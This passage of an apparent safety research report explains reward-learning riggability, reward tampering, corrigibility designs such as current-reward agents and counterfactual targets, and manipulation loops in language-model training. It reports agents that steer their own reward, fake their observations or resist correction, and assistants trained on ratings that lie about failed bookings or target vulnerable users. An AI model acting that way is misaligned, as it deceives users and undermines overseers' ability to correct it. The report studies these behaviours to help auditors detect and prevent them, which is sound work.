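| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | R_D | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 point under both reward functions. The child asks the mother anyway, because her answer leads it to learn the easier reward function. Armstrong and colleagues call this "sacrificing reward with certainty", meaning that another policy is sure to do better under every reward function the learning process could produce.

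They proved that an agent that maximises V never does this if its learning process is unriggable. If the process is riggable, some relabelling of the reward functions would make the best policy do it. A relabelling substitutes different reward functions, in a way that preserves averages, without changing how the agent learns. Subtracting the mother's penalty from both functions is one example. Without the penalty, asking the mother didn't reduce the reward under either function, so the child sacrificed nothing, although the process was just as riggable. An auditor who sees no sacrifice under the current rewards therefore can't conclude that the process is unriggable.

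In principle, an auditor can't tell from behaviour alone whether a learner can influence which reward function it learns. Suppose each complete history h is given a combined score, Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R(h). An agent with this score as its permanent reward would choose the same policies as the learner, but its process is uninfluenceable because it doesn't learn a reward.

A learner can also act first and then set its goal to reward what it has already done. *reward function learning the learning process* describes a robot that can set its own goal to cooking or washing by pushing a lever. Its best plan is to cook pizzas first and then walk over to set the lever to cooking. The walk produces no pizzas and only makes the earlier cooking count toward the robot's reward.

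A rule that seems careful can be riggable too. In another example from *Learning and manipulating learning*, an AI has to learn whether people prefer cake or death from two guards, one of whom always lies. Under one rule, the AI immediately picks a guard at random, asks, and acts on the answer. This is proper learning even though the answer may be a lie, because the AI learns a fact about what that guard says. Under a more sensible-looking rule, the AI works out who is honest, asks that guard once it is sure, and then acts on the answer. But if the AI expects the honest guard to say "cake" and death is easier to bring about, it does better by never becoming sure, or by forcing the guard to change the answer before asking.

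### The gridworld runs

Armstrong and colleagues tested the parent example on a grid of twelve squares. Money is one square north of the agent's starting position, and a stethoscope is one square south. The father is one square west and the mother is two squares east. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under R_B, reaching the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 under R_D, and every step reduces the reward by 0.1 under both. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function. If it visits neither, it gives each function a probability of one half.

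The researchers trained agents by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation, and repeated each set-up 1,000 times. They treated the mother's answer as correct. Their benchmark was an agent whose reward function is defined as what the mother would say, whether or not the agent asks her.

| Beliefs about the parents | Verdict | What the ordinary learner does | Nominal value | True value | Yardstick agent |
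|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

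With the beliefs in the first row, the agent knows that the mother will say "banker", yet it walks to her and back before taking the money. This takes five steps instead of one. The agent needs to make the trip only because the rule requires her answer to appear in its history. Going straight to the money would be better under both reward functions, so this is also a case of sacrificing reward with certainty.

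The second row is worse, because the agent avoids asking a question whose answer it already knows. If it asked, R_D would become certain and the money would be worth nothing. By not asking, it keeps the probability of R_B at one half and values the money at 5, minus 0.1 for the step. Under the correct reward function, its total reward is −0.1.

This row also shows that influenceability depends on the available options. If the agent could only choose which parent to ask, the same beliefs would make the process uninfluenceable, since both parents say "doctor". The process is influenceable because the agent can also ask nobody, which gives a default of one half that conflicts with what the agent already believes.

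In the third row, the agent asks the father because he is nearer. It expects 9.7 if he says "banker" and 0.7 if he says "doctor", an average of 5.2. But the father disagrees with the mother half the time, and then the agent fetches the wrong object and ends with −0.3. The true average over the four pairs of answers is (9.7 − 0.3 + 0.7 − 0.3)/4 = 2.45. A developer could not detect this shortfall from the agent's own estimate.

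These figures follow from arithmetic on the rewards and distances, so they aren't evidence of how often real systems behave this way. But they show that an ordinary learning algorithm can find these strategies without anyone building in a tendency to manipulate.

### Why reading the rule is not enough

The rows of the table use the same rule and grid and differ only in the beliefs. An auditor therefore can't tell whether the process is riggable just by reading the code that turns feedback into reward.

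Suppose the child considers all four pairs of answers equally likely and then finds the mother's diary, which makes it 90% likely that she will say "banker". The father is still equally likely to give either answer. The child can now raise the probability of "banker" from 0.5 to 0.9 by asking the mother instead of the father, so the process has become riggable. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* concludes that unriggable processes are generally unstable unless they are also uninfluenceable, because they depend on a balance between beliefs that most new information would upset.

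This is consistent with the definition, which covers every partial history and so includes every update the learner could make by Bayes' rule. If the prior allowed for diaries, finding one is among the partial histories, and the process was riggable from the start. If it didn't, the original verdict was correct for a world without diaries, but the child's world turned out to contain one. Ordinary learning within the prior can't make an unriggable process riggable, but retraining that changes the prior or adding possibilities it left out can.

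Developers do both. A new round of pretraining could give a system a better idea of which labellers are lenient, and so a reason to send its work to them. The system might also learn for the first time that people can be flattered into approving an answer. The reward-learning code could be identical before and after, with the same cryptographic hash, but the earlier verdict would no longer apply.

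New abilities have a similar effect. In *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, a bot gives access to users who type in the right password. Its developers give it the seemingly harmless ability to message users and ask for the password. The bot can also use this ability to tell users the password, and it gets the most reward by telling everyone and then letting them in. An auditor should therefore repeat the check whenever the system gains a new tool or communication channel.

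A safer approach is for the developer to specify η, the link from facts to rewards, and have the system work out its reward from η and its current beliefs. The learning process is then uninfluenceable by construction, whatever probabilities the learner gives to the environments that η covers. But η doesn't cover environments that nobody thought of. Its terms also need exact meanings, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that even "asking" and "parent" would have to be defined.

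A full check needs the same sum calculated twice, once with the learner's beliefs and once with the auditor's best estimate of the real world. The first calculation shows whether the learner has a motive to steer. The second would reveal effects on its reward that it has by accident, since a learner with mistaken beliefs may affect its reward without any such motive. For example, if the learner thinks all four pairs are equally likely but the parents actually disagree, its choice of parent decides the career even though it isn't trying to.

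### Why nobody can run this check on a large neural model

To check this completely, the auditor needs the reward probabilities for every complete history, the environments the learner considers possible, the probability it gives each one, and the actions it can take. The auditor must then confirm that no action after any partial history shifts the expected reward function. In the parent example, this takes one comparison. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each of ten steps, there are 10²⁰ complete histories, so the auditor would need a proof that relies on the structure of the process.

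A designer could write such a system with an explicit prior, and an auditor could at least read that prior. A large neural network has no list of environments or table of probabilities. Whatever serves as its prior is spread across its weights, and the interpretability methods described earlier don't recover it completely. *Learning and manipulating learning* also warns that mixing Bayesian updating with function approximation isn't proper learning in this sense and may be open to exploitation. This warning applies to essentially every reward-learning system in commercial use, because they use neural networks, which are function approximators.

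Researchers have tested whether language models behave as if they had a prior by checking whether their beliefs form a martingale, as a Bayesian learner's must. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) had models continue sequences of simulated coin flips. Their predictions mostly satisfied the martingale property over short continuations but departed from it significantly over longer ones.

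In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used ordinary multiple-choice questions, for which they could compute a model's exact probability for each option. They had Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answer the same question repeatedly, with its previous answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling, even though it received no new evidence. Kim and colleagues note that settled averages are necessary for a martingale but don't prove that there is one. Showing the model a few of its own independent answers beforehand reduced the drift.

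When a model reasons at length, its starting opinion can also predict how it will change its mind. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had a second language model rate how strongly an answer supported a claim at its beginning and at its end, then fitted a straight line to the changes:

change in belief = M · (starting belief) + constant

If one answer moves from 0.8 to 0.9 and another from 0.3 to 0.2, M is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the model tends to move further in the direction it already leaned. For a Bayesian reasoner, M should be 0 on average. He et al. found widespread violations in forecasting, in debates about values and in judgements of academic papers. However, a score of 0 doesn't show that belief changes are unpredictable. If every belief rose by 0.1, M would be 0 even though the change would be perfectly predictable.

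These experiments tested beliefs about facts and opinions, not reward learning, so they don't show that any system rigs its reward. They matter because the definition of "unriggable" uses an average over a single prior ξ. If a model's probabilities drift predictably without new evidence, the auditor has no single prior to put into the formula.

Newer models may do better, since several of the models in the other experiments are now old and *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models updated their beliefs more consistently with the theorem. But a perfectly consistent network could still have a prior that nobody can read. He and colleagues measured only the beliefs that models expressed, because measuring internal ones remains an open problem. A system with a motive to steer its reward might also have a motive to misreport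 what it expects its labellers to say.

An auditor can still measure influence without reading any beliefs. If the developer runs the same learning process several times with different policies, the auditor can use one of the distances between reward functions described earlier to check whether the average learned reward differs between policies. A consistent difference would show that the choice of policy affects the learned reward. Finding no difference would be evidence only about the policies tested, which may not include the most effective manipulation.

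For systems that learn from people, a realistic verification result is probably a measured amount of influence rather than none. *reward function learning the learning process* argues that human feedback generally makes the learning process riggable, because the agent's actions affect the people giving the feedback, and suggests that developers might accept a little rigging in exchange for other benefits. One such benefit is being able to correct the system while it runs. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a process that people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable, so a developer who wants to revise the labelling instructions halfway through training can't also promise an unriggable process.

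## Designs that keep the reward source out of the learner's reach

A developer can choose a design that gives a large network less incentive to steer its own reward learning, even if nobody can calculate how far the network could steer it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) compares several such designs. It defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, as opposed to exploiting a flaw in a reward function that works as written. An agent can tamper with the reward function itself, by editing its code or misleading the people who update it, or with the information the function receives.

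### Reading incentives from a diagram

Everitt and colleagues draw each design as a causal influence diagram, a graph in which square decision nodes stand for the agent's actions, diamond-shaped utility nodes for the rewards it maximises, and round chance nodes for all other variables. A solid arrow means that one variable can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision node shows the information the agent has when it decides.

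An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its reward. In a causal diagram, an agent can have an instrumental goal to influence a variable only if the variable lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. One path runs from the choice of posts to the user's opinions and on to the clicks, so the system may gain by making users more emotional and therefore more predictable. If the developer instead rewards the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model, no path from the choice of posts to the reward runs through the user's opinions. An auditor would still have to check how the developer trained that model, because if the training data came from users whose opinions earlier posts had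 already shifted, the predictions would reflect that manipulation.

A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't establish one. An arrow means only that an effect is possible, and the posts may not change anyone's opinions. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. Ruling out a goal depends on the missing arrows, and each missing arrow is an assumption made by whoever drew the diagram. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, point out that a model is accurate only if it gets these relationships right. An auditor should therefore ask for evidence for each missing arrow that matters.

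The analysis also concerns the training objective, not the trained network. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an agent's intentions, which are about why it chose its policy, from whether optimal policies would benefit from controlling something. A policy with an inner alignment problem could pursue a goal that the diagram of its training objective rules out.

### Rocks and diamonds

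In the main example of Everitt and colleagues, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so θ_diamond should be 1 and θ_rock should be −1. The reward function initially favours rocks. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also step on two other squares that switch the numbers between −1 and 1.

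An agent that maximises the reward it will receive sets both numbers to 1 and collects everything. One diamond and one rock in the goal area then give a reward of 2 per step, although the intended reward is 0. In the diagram, a path runs from the agent's action through the next reward function to the next reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more generally that if an agent can rewire its reward to exceed any genuine reward, doing so is its best policy whatever it believes about the world.

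Using the two switches counts as tampering only because the designer assumed that the agent would leave them alone and wouldn't walk around the user. Nothing in the grid marks the switches as off limits. A developer therefore has to declare these assumptions before an auditor can look for violations.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

One remedy changes which reward function the agent uses to compare plans. At step k, the two kinds of agent maximise

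standard agent: Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

current-reward agent: Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Here Sₜ is the state at a later step t, and Θₜ is the parameters of the reward function at that step. The standard agent scores each future state with the reward function it will have at that step. The current-reward agent scores every future state with the function it has now, so a plan doesn't score higher just because it changes the reward function later.

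A new reward function would still change what the agent does tomorrow. Everitt and colleagues call an agent "TI-considering" (TI for time-inconsistency) if it takes this change into account when planning, and "TI-ignoring" if it doesn't. On the grid, a TI-considering agent predicts that meeting the user would make it switch to diamonds. That switch scores badly under today's function, so the agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would always follow today's function. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and ends up gathering diamonds. It also has no reason to seek the user out, so it would probably keep gathering rocks if the user were off its route.

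*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) had earlier proved related results for agents that can rewrite their own utility functions. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it set its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose it would win 60% of its games without the change but only 5% with it, because it would no longer care which moves it made.

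| Agent | How it judges the future | Value of no change | Value of setting utility to 1 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 0.6 | 1 | Makes the change |
| Ignorant | By today's function, assuming it will keep playing as it does now | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either, since it sees no difference |
| Realistic | By today's function, predicting how it would play after the change | 0.6 | 0.05 | Leaves its utility alone |

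The ignorant agent corresponds to the TI-ignoring design and the realistic agent to the TI-considering one. The 2016 paper proves that an optimal realistic agent makes only self-modifications that are harmless by its original utility function. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. The proof does not cover tampering with the chess program to report wins that never happened.

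The realistic agent also resists its designers. If they gave it the wrong utility function, it has a reason to stop them from fixing it. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned, it has a reason to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. The ignorant agent is indifferent to such changes, so people can correct it, but it may also damage itself by accident. Which design is better depends on whether it matters more to protect the utility function from accidents or to let people change it.

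If the program has an explicit planner, an auditor can check in the code that it scores every simulated step with the current reward function. Unlike a TI-ignoring planner, a TI-considering one also needs predictions of later reward functions. Without a planner, whether the agent is TI-considering or TI-ignoring may depend on the learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring, while some variants of SARSA, a related algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually takes, may be naturally TI-considering.

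The auditor must also confirm that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores only states of the world. If other agents can read the function, for instance, the agent might gain by changing it to look more cooperative. For a TI-considering agent, the auditor must also confirm that the reward function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might change the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

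### A working version and what it needs

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned the idea into a training method. When the agent records a new step of experience, the program trains two copies of the agent, one with the new step and one without it, then scores both with a frozen estimate of long-run reward. The agent learns from the step only if including it doesn't lower the score.

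The tests covered four grid tasks and three simulated robot tasks. In a version of the rocks and diamonds task, a switch raises the observed reward for each rock to 10. In a robot-arm task, the arm earns a false bonus of 50 for staying in one small region for 15 consecutive frames. Ordinary learners exploited these flaws. The new method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, even though the new method never had access to that reward.

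The filter needs a starting set of experience free of reward hacking, because otherwise its estimate can't separate hacking from progress. For the grid tasks, the researchers collected this set in copies of the environment with the flaw removed. For the robots, random behaviour was enough, because it rarely triggered the false bonuses. An auditor should therefore examine the starting data before trusting the filter.

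The auditor also has to know how accurate the estimate is. If the estimate is never off by more than ε, accepting a step makes the resulting policy at most 2ε worse than rejecting it would have. But this limit applies to each decision separately, so small losses could add up over thousands of accepted steps. The estimate is frozen during each comparison but trained between comparisons, so errors that pass the filter could also affect later decisions.

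To save computation, the program skips the comparison when the observed reward is close to what it predicted, so it would miss a hack that produces an unsurprising reward. In most of the experiments, the researchers also gave the scoring step the true rules of the environment, which a developer working outside a simulator usually couldn't do. In one task, for example, a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato, and the researchers supplied a model of the world that stayed accurate despite the bucket.

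The filter would presumably also block a genuine correction if the old estimate scored its results lower.

### Treating feedback as evidence about a fixed target

In another design, which Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, the agent's target is the reward function that the user intended. This function is fixed and the agent can't observe it, but feedback provides evidence about it. In the diagram, feedback affects the reward only through the agent's own later actions, so the agent's only reason to influence feedback is to make it more informative. On the grid, an agent that trusts the user visits them as soon as possible. The learning process is uninfluenceable in the sense of the previous section. The agent can still be dangerous, because it might forcibly interrogate the user to get more information.

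The weak point is the rule for interpreting feedback, which the designer has to supply because, as explained earlier, it can't be inferred from the data. Suppose the agent starts out thinking the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and its rule is that people press the button for what they want nine times in ten. If the agent bumps the user's hand onto the "rocks" button, the press is no evidence of what the user wants, but under the rule the agent still raises the probability of rocks to 0.9. An auditor should check that the rule covers feedback the agent has interfered with as well as honest feedback that contains mistakes.

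A wrong rule can also lead the agent to judge a correction uninformative and ignore it. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the same problem with shutdown. An agent that treats a shutdown command as evidence about its reward may disregard the command if it thinks the person is likely to be mistaken.

A developer might also take a programming shortcut that changes the design, by having the agent infer its best guess of the target from the feedback so far and judge all future plans by that guess. Suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want diamonds and not rocks, or rocks and not diamonds. The expected reward for each object is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Every plan scores 0, including a visit to the user, so the agent has no reason to ask. In a correct program, each simulated future includes what the agent would learn in it. After the visit, the agent would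 know which object to collect and would receive a reward of 1 per step. Everitt and colleagues warn that the shortcut produces a TI-ignoring agent. An auditor can check for the shortcut by seeing whether the planner updates the agent's beliefs inside each simulated future.

### Asking what people would have said

The counterfactual construction needs no hand-written rule about what feedback means. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. If an agent has to maximise whatever reward function someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence its target. If the target is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own reward function. But if the target is what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, the agent again can't influence it, because putting a note in the envelope doesn't change what would otherwise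 have been there.

Formally, the designer picks a default policy π and defines the probability of each reward function R in each environment μ as

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σₕ P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

The sum runs over the complete histories h that could occur if the agent followed π, and the original learning process ρ gives the probability of R for each history. The formula does not include the agent's real actions, so the new process is uninfluenceable even if ρ was riggable.

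In the career example, suppose the environment is one where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the default policy is to visit the mother, the target is the banker reward function with certainty. Visiting the father by default makes the target the doctor reward function, and tossing a coin to choose a parent gives each function a probability of one half. The default policy is therefore part of the fixed value specification, and the developer should declare it. The yardstick agent in the earlier gridworld table used this construction, with walking east to the mother as its default.

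The agent also has to predict what feedback people would have given under the default policy, and it can do so only if they respond to behaviour the same way in real and imagined cases. An auditor could test these predictions by sometimes running the default policy and comparing the actual feedback with the predicted feedback. The auditor should also check whether the default policy itself influences people, because that influence would carry over into the target.

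The main drawback is that the agent may ignore a real correction that people wouldn't have made under the default policy. Suppose a cleaning robot starts breaking vases, and its owner tells it to stop. If its default policy was to stand still in a cupboard, it would have broken nothing under that policy, and the owner wouldn't have given the order. The counterfactual target may therefore omit that order, even though the owner needs the robot to follow it.

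### Tampering with what the reward function sees

None of these designs stops an agent from feeding false information to a sound reward function. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time and can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and standing in the goal area.

Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's proposal to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world rather than its raw observations. In one example, an agent can place up to four fake diamonds in its view, but trying to add a fifth removes them all and reveals what is really there. A model therefore predicts future observations better if it tracks where the real diamonds are, and the reward function can read that information.

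The reward function has to interpret the predictive model's beliefs correctly. The model might store 90% confidence that a diamond is present as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version might store the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function still reads the first number, it now encourages the opposite behaviour. An auditor would have to check that the reward function reads the beliefs correctly after every retraining, and no existing method reads beliefs from a large neural network reliably enough to do this.

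Checking whether the agent and the reward function use the same observations is easier. An agent that corrupts shared observations also loses information it needs. If the two use different observations, the agent can falsify the reward function's observations while keeping its own accurate. An agent can do this when, for example, it has full logs of its work but the grader reads only its final report.

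### Correction against immunity

Letting people modify a learning process while it runs almost certainly makes it riggable. Suppose there is a 30% chance that people will notice a problem and change the agent's reward function, but only a 5% chance if the agent hides its logs. Hiding the logs then changes which reward function the agent can expect to have. A developer could remove this influence by fixing the whole learning process in advance, but then nobody could repair a mistake in it.

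Everitt and colleagues propose combining two designs. The agent learns about a target it can't influence, but it plans as if nobody would ever change the learning process, so it has no reason to prevent a change. If the learning goes wrong, people can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function, which turns the agent into a TI-ignoring one that they can correct directly. An auditor would need to confirm that the planner leaves out changes to the learning process, and that people can make the replacement while the agent is running.

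An older approach adjusts the reward to make the agent indifferent to being corrected. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes several ways to do this, including one that makes an agent behave as if a chosen event would never happen. An agent that plans as if no correction will ever come gains nothing by hiding its logs, but it also has no incentive to keep them readable.

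Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes giving the agent a positive reason to accept corrections. The designer first lets the agent refuse any update at no cost, so that it has no need for costlier ways of preventing one. The agent then receives, for each action,

value of the action under the original goal if the agent refused updates + δ if it accepts them

where δ is a small bonus. The agent maximises only this immediate reward and doesn't plan for later ones.

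Suppose a robot can go straight to its target, past a square that may trigger a shutdown request, or first take a detour to disable such requests. If it refused updates, the direct route would score 9 and the detour 8. A bonus δ of 0.1 for being willing to accept updates raises the direct route's score to 9.1 and the detour's to at most 8.1. The robot therefore goes straight and accepts a shutdown request if one comes. It has no reason to trigger a request on purpose, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept updates whether or not it receives one.

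Hudson proves that the transformed goal doesn't reward resistance to updates sent through designated channels, provided that the original goal places no value on the agent's goals themselves. The agent's behaviour may still affect which corrections people send, so the process can remain riggable even though the agent has lost its motive to resist. An auditor would need to confirm that the agent loses no reward by refusing updates and loses at least a little by blocking the channel, since without that loss it would have no reason to avoid blocking.

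## Feedback loops in language-model training

A language model can affect its own future rewards by changing the users who rate it, acting as its own judge, or writing answers that developers use to train the next reward model. Its existing values can also change what it learns from further training. Any of these would break the independence claim, but each leaves different evidence, so an auditor needs to know which records to ask for.

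### When the person giving feedback changes

In the formal account of riggability, a learner's actions could change which reward function it learned. An assistant's actions can also change the person whose preferences it is learning. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. A DR-MDP adds a set of "cognitive states", written θ, which cover everything that affects a person's judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, and the rule for change becomes

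T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a believer, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. The original Bob scores each showing at −100, and the believer scores it at 100. If doing nothing scores 0, a system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him, because showing conspiracy theories at each of three steps gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The original Bob would score the same three steps at −300 in total, and the believer at 300.

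No policy is best by both standards, so someone has to choose which version of Bob to judge by. Mathematics can't determine that choice, because the same numbers could describe a reluctant reader who comes to love books. Carroll and colleagues measure influence by comparing the person's cognitive state with what it would have been if the system had done nothing. This comparison shows whether the system changed someone, but not whether the change was bad, and a therapy or teaching assistant is supposed to change its users.

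Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found a weakness in each.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It can favour making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | It ignores earlier objections, and would convert Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in old preferences, and may still change the person |
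| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | It gives up on helping people's preferences improve beyond that, and can still favour influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, as long as the system leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | It may allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no planning ahead | It can still favour clickbait, and it limits what the system can do |
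| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that state |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state the person could reach, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | It may allow only inaction |

They liken standard training from human feedback to the final-reward objective, because people judge an answer after they have read it.

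Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A system that plans one step ahead would leave the original Bob alone, since the first showing loses 100 points. But it would still offer clickbait, which gets more engagement now and loses the user's trust later. A system that plans further ahead would avoid the clickbait but convert Bob.

An auditor can't detect this loop from ratings, because the believer's high scores are sincere. The auditor would need a record of what users wanted before they started using the system, and a record over time of what similar people who didn't use it wanted.

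### Training on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers train a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each round, they collected conversations between the latest model and users simulated by other language models, then trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

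In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to discourage the trip by asking, for example, whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who said they wanted to commit violence, steal or use drugs. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

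In those runs every user rated such answers well, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore reduced the share of vulnerable users to 2%. The model learned to recognise them from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while still answering other users appropriately. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

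Two attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the false claims, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

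This evidence comes from simulated users and fairly small models, although Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite Wen and colleagues' (2024) study with real people, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions. Paid annotators should be harder to target individually, because the model usually knows nothing about who will judge its answer.

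The most useful records for this loop are the training conversations from each round, with their ratings and any information the model had about each user. Williams and colleagues note that only the developer can check for the behaviour directly, because the check needs inputs like those in training. An auditor with these records could resend a user's request with a different user profile and see whether the advice changes.

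### Models that judge their own answers

InstructGPT's reward model stayed frozen while the policy trained. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model as both policy and reward model. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge answers. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times on a five-point scale. The researchers averaged the scores, paired the best answer with the worst, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The updated model then wrote and judged the answers for the next round.

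The scorer changed even though the researchers added no new examples of judging and kept the scoring instructions the same. On pairs of answers that people had ranked, it agreed with the human ranking 78.7% of the time before the first round of self-training, 80.4% after one round and 81.7% after two. The independence claim is false here, although the scorer improved on this measure.

Other results are less reassuring. The average length of the model's answers more than doubled over the two rounds, and judges often rate longer answers more highly. Yuan and colleagues did not establish whether the model was exploiting this tendency, and they ran no safety tests. The model's judgments also depended on the scoring instructions, as with other written rules that a judge has to interpret. Before any training in judging, the model agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs of answers with the chosen instructions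 but only 26.6% with another version.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Pan and colleagues, which found that a model's evaluations drift away from human judgement when the model both writes and evaluates.

Later work has extended the loop. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes the expectation behind it, that each round will improve both the answers and the judging. "Meta-rewarding" models, which *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes, also train on examples of judging that they produce themselves. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version in which the reward is simply the current policy's own log-probability for an answer:

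r_t(y|x) = log π_t(y|x)

Suppose the policy gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and the only other answer 0.4. If β is 1 and each round reaches the best policy for this reward, the formula from the DPO derivation squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The first answer's probability rises to 0.69 after one round and 0.84 after two. The answer that started with the higher probability gains more, whether or not it was right, because no new information about people's preferences enters the loop.

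To track these changes, an auditor needs the saved scoring model from every round and a fixed set of answers that people have ranked. Scoring that set with each version of the model would show how the scores have changed.

### Retraining the reward model on the policy's answers

A separate reward model can also depend on the policy. Developers often retrain it on the policy's latest answers to keep its scores accurate. Wang and colleagues measured how much of a policy's apparent improvement comes from exploiting a frozen reward model. They used two larger reward models as a "gold" standard of quality and computed

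capture index = 1 − (rise in gold score) / (rise in reward model's score)

An index of 0 means the whole gain is real by the gold standard, and an index of 1 means none of it is. After 600 training steps, the index was between 0.41 and 0.66. At 0.41, a rise of 1 in the reward model's score came with a rise of 0.59 in the gold score.

The policies learned different behaviors depending on the reward model used to train them. The two reward models, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama, each ranked 79.8% of held-out comparisons correctly, but neither could distinguish true answers from false ones. When Wang and colleagues asked about invented studies, laws and companies, policies trained with the Qwen reward model made up details in 97% to 100% of cases. Policies trained with the Llama reward model did so in only 17% to 30% of cases, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions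 unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. Sycophancy didn't increase, apparently because neither reward model gave higher scores for agreeing with the user.

If a developer then collects new comparisons from such a policy, the policy's habits limit which preferences labellers can express. Suppose the policy invents details in 97% of its answers and a labeller compares two answers drawn independently. In about 94% of pairs, both answers would contain invented details, so the comparison would give the new reward model no direct evidence that people prefer an honest "I can't verify this".

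Retraining can still help overall. According to Wang and colleagues, a 2025 study by Wolf and colleagues found that repeated rounds of training on human feedback reduced this kind of exploitation, although each round helped less than the one before. But retraining can't recover people's original preferences once the system has changed them. If Bob has come to believe conspiracy theories, he will sincerely ask for more of them in the feedback used to train the new reward model.

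For each comparison, the developer should record how it chose which answers to show and which version of the policy produced each one. An auditor can then check which kinds of answer have disappeared from the data between rounds and ask people to compare some answers of those kinds.

### Trusted checks during training

Developers can also interrupt the loop by checking some answers with a slower or more expensive evaluator during training. Two papers from October 2026 tested how often to check and how to respond when a check finds a problem.

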